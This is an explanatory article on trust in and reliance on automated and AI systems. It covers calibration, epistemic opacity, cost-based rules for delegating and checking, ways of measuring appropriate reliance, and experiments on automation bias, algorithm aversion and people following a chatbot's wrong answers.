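# Trust in automated systems: how far to rely on machines whose reasons we cannot follow

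## What does it mean to trust or rely on a machine?

Research on trust in automation, which spans psychology, engineering and philosophy, examines how people come to depend on machines that select information, make decisions or carry out actions for them, and when they are right to do so. Reliance is behaviour, and consists in acting on a machine's output or letting the machine act. A driver in an unfamiliar city relies on a navigation app when she follows its directions. She may also trust the app, which is a state of mind. She expects it to bring her to her hotel, and she could lose time or damage her car if it does not. The app's trustworthiness is how well it actually finds routes, which depends on the app and the roads, regardless of what she thinks of it.

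People can rely on a machine without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it, and neither shows whether the machine is trustworthy. A lost driver may follow an app she thinks is poor because she has nothing better. Another may think the same app is excellent but leave it off because typing in the address would take longer than the drive. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, an influential review of the research, therefore distinguished attitude from behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill.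 On their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An observer therefore cannot infer trust from behaviour alone. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the moral sense, in which failure amounts to betrayal, but Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help and something to lose.

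Later research on trust in machines owed much to Muir, who in 1987 extended models of trust between people to machines. Muir wanted users' trust to be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do. Designers were to make the machine's abilities and limits visible, and trainers were to correct false expectations. Muir and Moray later predicted that trust in a machine would develop as psychologists thought it did in close relationships, based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later study that used a simulated pasteurizer, reports that their 1996 results suggested the opposite order. If that is right, people may start with faith, before they have any experience of the machine.

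In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They traced much disuse to false alarms. If designers set an alarm for a rare fault so that it misses nothing, most of its alarms will be false, and operators start to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard to what is left for the human to do. Lee and See's cases of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

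Lee and See argue that the attitude of trust matters in a control room because it guides how much operators rely on a machine when fully understanding it is impractical. An operator who could watch every step of a machine's work, and knew what each step should be, would have little need for trust. As systems grow more complex and situations arise that no procedure covers, operators replace direct supervision with expectations about what the machine will do. This psychological claim explains how people manage without full understanding, but not whether the machine deserves their trust.

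### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits capability. Numbers make these three measures easier to understand, if we simplify a driver's trust to the share of trips on which she expects a good route.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Suppose a navigation app finds a good route on 90 trips out of 100. A driver who expects 90 good routes has calibrated trust. One who expects 99 overtrusts the app and will tend to follow its bad routes. One who expects 60 distrusts it and will tend to check a paper map when she does not need to.

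Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the app finds a good route on 60% of trips in Lisbon, 80% in Lyon and 95% in Leeds, and a driver who knows all three cities expects 78%, 80% and 82%. Her average expectation, 80%, is close to the true average of about 78%, but her trust varies by only 4 points while capability varies by 35. She therefore trusts the app far too much in Lisbon and too little in Leeds. Her brother expects 40%, 60% and 75%. His calibration is poor because every estimate is 20 points too low, but his trust changes by exactly as much as the app's capability does, so adding 20 points to each estimate would correct them all.

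Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to one part or function of a machine. Suppose an app finds good routes 98% of the time and predicts free parking spaces correctly 50% of the time. A driver who trusts the whole app at 74%, the average of the two, trusts its routes 24 points too little and its parking predictions 24 points too much. Trust has temporal specificity when it follows the machine's capability from one moment to the next. Suppose instead that routes are good on 98% of ordinary trips but only 58% of trips during sudden road closures, and that one trip in ten meets a closure. Over the year, 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 58 = 94% of routes are good. A driver who keeps her trust at 94% all year is right on average but trusts the app 36 points too much whenever roads close. A single overall accuracy figure can therefore at best help her calibrate her trust, but it doesn't show where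 or when she should be careful.

To study whether trust is well calibrated, experimenters must know both what people expect of a machine and what it can do. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 aimed at calibrating trust. They left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. None of the 96 was a field study, so the evidence on calibration comes from laboratories and online panels, where participants (often students) seldom have as much to lose as a ship's crew.

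Measuring calibration also requires a right answer to compare against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. A decision aid correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the aid about distance, but other things mattered too, and the aid did not assess whether to wait for the fog to clear or turn back. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for what decision theorists call small worlds, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. They object that researchers have extended it to medical, legal and personal decisions, where people may not have settled their goals and the machine's advice may change them. The objection is fair, but it limits the measure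 more than it refutes it, because the hiker still needed to know whether the aid could measure a path.

### Kinds of opacity

Lee and See list three things a driver could base her trust on, which are the machine's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another. For example, a driver who has been given many good routes may conclude that the method behind them is sound. Trust that rests on only one of these bases tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. When users can't see how a machine works, they can't base their trust on its process and must rely more on its performance and purpose.

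A machine whose reasons we cannot follow is usually called epistemically opaque. In the most cited definition, from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of the process at t. He called it essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. Opacity on this definition is relative to a person and a moment. An app can be opaque to a driver but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and it may become clear to the driver after a year of study.

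The word therefore covers conditions with quite different remedies. One such condition is secrecy. The company behind the app may withhold its traffic data or its rule for ranking roads, and publishing them would fix that. Another is lack of expertise. Computer science courses routinely teach methods for finding the shortest path through a network, so a driver who does not know them can learn them or ask somebody who has.

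Complexity that no human could survey is a harder case. Suppose the app's traffic forecast takes a billion arithmetical steps. Somebody who checked one step a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years. Neither publishing the code nor having expert training solves this problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) is concerned with this kind of opacity, which affects all users equally, including the builders. Present-day AI has a great deal of it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by a training procedure, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats their opacity as intrinsic to their mathematics, and not merely a product of secrecy or bad documentation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes large language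 models as opaque in principle as well as in practice.

Training is also hard to follow. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish not knowing what patterns a finished network has learned from not understanding how it learned them. Designers have full access to the learning process, yet it still surprises them. Stein and Raidl trace this to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow large, each adjustment feeds back into the next, and the course of training depends on the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. That conclusion is tentative, because the argument relies on a comparison with complex natural systems, and people understand a good deal about one such system, the weather. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic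 Opacity*, goes further in one respect, holding that some opacity does not arise from the person's limitations at all.

The phrase "epistemically relevant" is the weak point in Humphreys' definition. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that under this definition a computer simulation may not count as opaque, however we divide it into steps. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, scientists can know what each one yields, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition is relevant, so again the simulation is not opaque. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This notion seems more useful for someone deciding what to rely on, because she can say that a traffic forecast is more opaque than a bus timetable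 without first counting the relevant elements of either.

Whether opacity should trouble someone who relies on a machine is a separate question. Humphreys pointed to scientific instruments, where philosophers have long argued over whether an observer must know what happens between input and output before believing what the instrument shows. Computational reliabilists think a reliable process is enough, even if nobody can follow it. Their view makes it more pressing to know what counts as evidence of reliability.

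### Convenience, complexity and reliability

The subject has become more urgent because machines save people more effort than they used to and their workings have become harder to follow. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley already saw machines taking over more work as more capable computers became available at low cost. Their example of sophisticated automation was the automatic landing of aircraft. A quarter of a century later, Wischnewski and colleagues listed credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and judicial sentencing, along with advice on what to wear and whom to date. Neural networks now do much of this work, so the machines that save more effort have also tended to be harder to follow.

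Neither is evidence that a machine is reliable. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds, the odds that the app is reliable, once the driver has noticed how convenient it is, equal her earlier odds multiplied by

P(convenient | reliable) / P(convenient | unreliable).

An app spares its user the trouble of reading a map whether the route is good or bad. Because this convenience is equally probable in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and if she began with even odds that the route is good, she should still have even odds.

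We cannot judge whether a machine is reliable from its opacity alone. Suppose engineers train two neural networks of the same size to give directions, one on accurate traffic records and the other on scrambled ones. Nobody can follow the workings of either, but only the first gives directions worth following. Opacity does harm by removing one way to find out whether a machine is reliable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* cites image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Such a classifier can do well in tests as long as the wolves in the photographs stand in snow and the dogs do not. Somebody who could see what it was responding to could spot the flaw before it misclassified a husky.

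Convenience and complexity are no reason to trust a machine without evidence from use or testing, but they can come with such evidence. Drivers abandon an app that keeps getting them lost, so a convenient app with millions of users has held up in use to some extent. Engineers put up with complicated models largely because these often do better in tests than simple ones. Continued use is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a driver who arrives ten minutes late by a poor route seldom discovers that there was a better one. She could check, but that is part of the effort the app saves her.

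## How much should one rely on a machine whose accuracy is known?

A person who knows how often a machine is right can work out whether to use it and whether to check its output. Both decisions compare expected losses, meaning average losses over many similar tasks. Knowing the accuracy is a large assumption, since testers can only estimate it from a limited number of trials, but it helps to work out first how much a person should rely on the machine if they knew its accuracy.

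### Whether to delegate

Suppose a bookkeeper can fill in a tax form herself or let a program do it. Call her accuracy p_h and the program's p_m, so that she makes an error with probability 1 − p_h and the program with probability 1 − p_m. An error costs L. Her own effort costs k_h, and the effort of using the program costs k_m. The expected cost of doing the form by hand is k_h + (1 − p_h)L, and the expected cost of delegating it is k_m + (1 − p_m)L. Delegating is cheaper when

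(p_h − p_m)L < k_h − k_m.

The left side is the extra loss she should expect if the program is less accurate than she is, and the right side is the effort it saves her.

Suppose a person gets 97% of forms right, a program gets 95% right, and using the program saves her $30 of effort per form. If each error leads to a $1,000 fine, the program's extra errors cost an average of 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 a form. That is less than the $30 she saves, so she should use the program. If the fine is $10,000, the extra errors cost $200 a form, and she should do the work herself. The two options break even when the fine is $30/0.02 = $1,500. Convenience can therefore justify handing work to a less accurate machine, but only when the stakes are low. If the program were at least as accurate as she is and still saved effort, she should use it whatever the fine.

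Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of claims that AI saves time, recommends publishing the break-even figure so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give data on a clinician who read 38 cases with and without an AI's output. Working alone, the clinician matched a panel of experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts in 15. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. If it is real, then under the delegation rule the AI is worth using only if an error is less harmful than losing the time of about six unaided readings.

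The rule also treats all errors as equally costly, which is seldom true of alarms. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) had already given a more general criterion, which separates misses from false alarms and accounts for how often failures happen. Suppose a sensor misses 1% of leaks in a pipeline and raises a false alarm on 5% of days without a leak, while an inspector misses 10% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of such days. A missed leak costs $10,000 and a false alarm $50. If the pipe leaks one day in 1,000, the sensor's errors cost about $2.60 a day and the inspector's $1.50. If it leaks one day in 100, the sensor's errors cost about $3.50 a day and the inspector's $10.50. The better choice therefore depends on how often the pipe leaks, even when the accuracy of both stays the same.

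### Whether to check

The bookkeeper can also delegate the form and then check it. Let a check cost c and catch an error, if there is one, with probability d. Without a check she should expect to lose (1 − p_m)L. A check removes a share d of that loss, so it is worth its cost when

c < (1 − p_m)dL.

Suppose a program gets 95% of forms right, each wrong form brings a $1,000 fine, and a check costs $20 and catches 60% of errors. Checking saves on average 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30 a form in fines, so it is worthwhile. If a new version of the program gets 98% right, checking saves only $12 and is no longer worthwhile. If the fine then rises to $5,000, checking saves $60 and is worthwhile again.

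The quality of the check matters just as much. Suppose the program is again right 95% of the time and the fine is $1,000, but she only skims the form and catches 10% of errors. The check saves $5 and still costs $20, so she would do better not to check. At these stakes, a $20 check has to catch at least 40% of errors to pay for itself. For the clinician mentioned above, Huang and colleagues estimate that checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the single case by which the clinician with the AI outperformed the AI alone.

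The rule applies when correcting an error she has found costs nothing. If a correction costs R, she should replace L with L − R. With R = $400, the 60% check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $600 = $18, which is less than the $20 it costs.

Manufacturers have long used a version of this rule for checks that catch every fault. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains how the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied it to incoming parts. In one example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing made sense only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The company tested every circuit, though only about 0.015% were bad. By "no inspection", Deming still meant inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's quality had not changed. A bookkeeper has the same reason to check a form now and then, even when checking every form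 would cost more than it saved.

The table compares the expected cost per form, in dollars, of all three ways of working, assuming that her effort costs $40 a form and the program costs $10 a form. The accuracies are the same as before.

| Cost of an error | By hand | Delegate, no check | Delegate, check catches 60% | Delegate, check catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 39 |
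| $1,000 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| $10,000 | 340 | 510 | 230 | 480 |

If the machine's work is checked well, delegation is the cheapest choice even with $10,000 at stake, because errors remain in only 2% of forms, compared with 3% if she does them herself. If the check is poor, she should do the $10,000 form by hand. High stakes therefore rule out delegating for convenience only when nobody can check the machine well enough.

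*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on economically valuable work, calculates how much faster experts work with a model's help. It counts the model's time, the expert's time to review the result and, when the result is not good enough, the expert's time to do the task. OpenAI had announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. As Lijo points out, GPT-5 (2025) made experts 1.12 to 1.39 times faster after review and repair. Later models need less repair, but experts still have to review the work. Even a perfect model would make them at most 3.6 times faster in that workflow, unless they reviewed less.

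### How long to check

People also choose how thoroughly to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a step-by-step form of the checking rule, in which a better check is worth buying if its extra cost is less than the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors it catches, times the loss from an error. Suppose the bookkeeper's $20 check catches 60% of errors and a $50 check would catch 90%. If the program is right 95% of the time, the extra $30 saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × $1,000 = $15 when an error costs $1,000 and $75 when it costs $5,000, so she should pay for the better check only in the second case.

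Lijo treats checking as a steady search that finds more errors in the first minutes than in later ones. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worth the time until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes a draft if 10% of drafts start with an error, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. A better machine therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain errors and checking is no longer worth the time.

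That exact result depends on how errors turn up during a search, and it holds only roughly for other patterns. Lijo's conclusion about over-trust depends less on the pattern. A worker who thinks the machine is better than it is will tend to check less and let more errors through, however those errors turn up. In his example, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but the extra errors leave everyone together 33.5 minutes worse off. A worker who thinks the rate is ten times its true value wastes about 7 minutes. Both figures are for machines that make errors often enough that checking would be worthwhile under either belief. Somebody unsure of a machine's accuracy should therefore lean towards checking too much.

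Lijo tested how a stated error rate affected an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test involved no people, and they may respond less directly to a stated error rate.

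### What the rules leave out

Both rules use a single accuracy for every case. A program that is right on 95% of forms overall might be right on 98% of ordinary forms but only 68% of those with foreign income, which make up a tenth of the total. With a $1,000 fine for an error and the $20 check that catches 60% of errors, a check saves an average of $12 in fines on an ordinary form and $192 on a foreign one. After paying for the checks, the bookkeeper gains $10 a form by checking every form. If she checks only the foreign ones, she gains $17.20 a form, averaged over all forms.

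Sometimes a machine, or a quick test of its output, gives a confidence level for each case. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. Suppose a careful review costs $20 and always gives the right answer, accepting a wrong form costs $1,000, and rejecting a right one costs $100. The bookkeeper should accept a form if the confidence that it is right is above 98%, reject it if the confidence is below 20%, and review it otherwise. These thresholds work only if the confidence levels are accurate.

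The person who decides whether to rely on a machine may not bear most of the cost of its errors. Suppose a bookkeeper makes errors on 3% of forms when she works by hand, and a program would save her $30 of effort a form if she used its output without checking it. Each error costs her $1,000 in lost business and costs her client $10,000. When the program is right 93% of the time, its extra errors would cost her $40 a form, so she works by hand. When it improves to 95%, they would cost her only $20, so she switches. The program's improvement therefore raises the client's expected loss from $300 to $500 a form.

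Huang and colleagues find the same effect in a general model of employers and workers. It arises because workers save their own effort and bear only part of the loss, even though they are neither careless nor mistaken about the AI. Those who are poor at checking do the most damage. In this model, a small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more. Rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe leads them to check in a wider range of cases.

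Expected costs are also a poor guide when one error could be ruinous. A firm with $150,000 in the bank might delegate a task to save $30 each time, with an added one in 10,000 chance of losing $200,000. The expected loss is $20, so by the delegation rule the firm should go ahead. Over 1,000 tasks it would save $30,000 but have an almost one in ten chance of going bankrupt. An average over many tasks is little use to a firm that may not survive to complete them, and even less use when the harm is a death. Sheridan and Parasuraman therefore discussed criteria other than expected value.

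Finally, the rules count one user's errors at a time, so a user who follows them would overlook the harm when many people make the same mistake. If 1,000 bookkeepers each misread a new tax provision 3% of the time, about 30 will get it wrong, and the others may notice. If they all use one program and it misreads the provision, all 1,000 will get it wrong, and there will be no differing answers to reveal the mistake. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this problem for readers who rely on AI summaries of published papers. If careful papers are right 90% of the time and AI-written papers all repeat the AI's answer, the AI's wrong answers become the majority view once more than 44% of papers are AI-written. Beyond that point, the summary is right only when the AI is.

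### Measuring appropriate reliance

To study whether people rely on machines when they should, researchers have to decide what counts as success. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI and found three views. Ten of the experiments took the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, in which researchers compare the final answer with the one the person gave before seeing the advice. The other two took the "dominance" view, in which researchers also use the first answer but judge whether the machine's influence was helpful or harmful.

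The views differ on cases in which a person and a machine independently make the same mistake. The traditional view classes this as over-reliance, and the dominance view classes it as "detrimental reliance". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view, exclude such cases in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on herself. Their two ratios are relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance, which is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

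Suppose the bookkeeper decides whether each of 100 expenses is tax-deductible, then sees the program's answer and may change her own. When the two answers agree, she keeps hers.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer right | 65 | 10 (she keeps her answer in 7) |
| Her first answer wrong | 20 (she switches in 12) | 5 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 70%. The traditional measure gives her a higher score for accepting good advice, because it counts all 77 of the program's 85 correct answers that she ends up agreeing with (91%), including 65 that she already had right. She finishes with 65 + 12 + 7 = 84 right, compared with 75 if she had worked alone and 85 for the program alone. To beat the program, she would have to correct more of its errors (here 7) than she rejects of its correct answers (here 8).

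Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw advice without explanations switched to correct advice in 29.59% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.87%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but that seems too generous, because participants accepted wrong advice in about 28% of cases, almost as often as they accepted correct advice. They seem mostly to have kept their first answers, as people may do when an experiment makes them commit to one. In a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants without explanations overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases. Such figures show good judgement only if people also accept correct advice much more often than wrong advice.

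Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct, since a person can follow wrong advice for good reasons. Suppose that when the bookkeeper and the program disagree, the program is right on 18 of 20 domestic expenses but only 2 of 10 foreign ones. Her best policy is to follow the program on domestic expenses and her own judgment on foreign ones. Added to the 65 right answers where the two agree, this would give her 18 domestic and 8 foreign, for a total of 91. Even then she would follow wrong advice twice and reject correct advice twice, through no fault of her own.

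Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in two. The bookkeeper got 84 right, 7 fewer than the ideal. She followed the program in 15 of the 30 disagreements, but the best policy was to follow it in 20. If she had chosen the best 15, all of them domestic, she could have expected to get 87 right. So she lost 4 answers by following the program too seldom ("reliance loss") and 3 by following it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss"). A colleague might follow it in 20 disagreements but choose them badly and get only 83 right. All 8 of his lost answers would be discrimination loss, so advice to follow the program more often or less often would not help him.

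Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and found that most participants were in the colleague's position. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this did little harm to their results. Following it on the wrong questions did far more. The main estimate probably exaggerates this second harm, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows more than anyone could have known, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion. Benk and Sokol object that this method, like calibration, suits only decisions whose options and outcomes are already settled.

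Many researchers still ask people how much they trust a machine. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that the answers "do not necessarily reveal" whether people rely on the machine appropriately. Two experiments suggest why. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust and reliance questionnaire followed an AI's advice more often, and the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with more trust switched to correct advice more often but also resisted wrong advice less often. A questionnaire can help predict how much people will rely on a machine, but it doesn't show whether they will rely on it in the right cases.

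Researchers usually apply these measures without subtracting the effort of checking. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer and chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. By the checking rule, a check that caught 60% of the errors would have been worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 12 = 3.6 cents, or about 11 seconds of work at €12 an hour. Some apparent over-reliance in paid experiments may therefore be a sensible response to low stakes. A tax adviser or a doctor has more to lose, but 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

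## How do people decide whether to accept a machine's answer?

People seldom know how often a machine is right, so they have to judge the answer in front of them instead of relying on the rules for delegating and checking. Psychologists have studied this decision since the 1990s, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people follow a machine even when evidence on the same screen contradicts it, while in others they stop using a machine that has just outperformed them.

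### Automation bias in simulated flight

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it with a basic flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges never did.

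In one experiment, an automated aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Missing an event because a machine did not announce it is called an omission error. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Following a machine's wrong instruction is called a commission error.

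Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those 12 events did at least 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88, as it might well do in a real cockpit.

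The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Many still seem to have relied on it to watch for events, because those who said it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission. In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither working in pairs nor being told to verify all of the aid's output made a detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. The first experiment involved little more than an hour of flying, so it cannot show any complacency that may develop over months of reliable service.

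### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people can also trust a machine too little. In their first study, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Others made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more predictions. People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38.

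Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four.

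Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice and let them guess again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards it:

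weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Participants gave the same advice more weight if it carried the algorithm label. When guessing a weight, they moved an average of 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, such as from 143 pounds to 152 when the advice was 163. They moved 30% of the way when they thought the advice came from other people. The algorithm label also increased the average shift from 21% to 37% for predictions of songs' chart positions, and from 26% to 38% for predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

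The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because the difference came from whether participants saw the algorithm's errors. Logg's participants never saw it make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than the human forecaster when they had seen no results from it.

The alternative to the machine also mattered. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between a model and their own judgment, and people tend to give too little weight to advice from anybody. Even when the algorithm's advice was nearly perfect, Logg's participants moved less than halfway towards it. When Logg's team had people choose between an algorithm and themselves, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Attachment to one's own judgment is only part of the explanation, because seeing the model err still put people off it in one of Dietvorst's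 studies where the alternative was a stranger's forecast. Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject the model for the whole paid round, while most of Logg's could adjust their answers part of the way towards the advice.

People therefore seem to begin with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once they see it fail. This fits the pasteurizer studies, which suggested that trust in machines may start with faith. Expertise can also lead people to reject advice. Professionals who made national security forecasts gave less weight to the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A wrong forecast is exposed when the result comes in, but most chatbot users may never see a failure because a wrong answer can read just like a right one.

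### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this question in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each person tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

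In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These percentages include puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot. People consulted it on slightly more than half of all puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where one was available, whether or not they consulted the chatbot.

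The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% but hardly changed how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was set to give right answers and 12.1% when it was set to give wrong ones.

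The third experiment paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment.

| | Solved without the chatbot | Solved, chatbot set to be right | Solved, chatbot set to be wrong | Wrong answers followed, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
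| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

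Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those with access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 among those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings did not differ reliably between puzzles with right and wrong advice.

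Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". In their three experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot on a puzzle and it was wrong, they surrendered in 73.2% of cases. They rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

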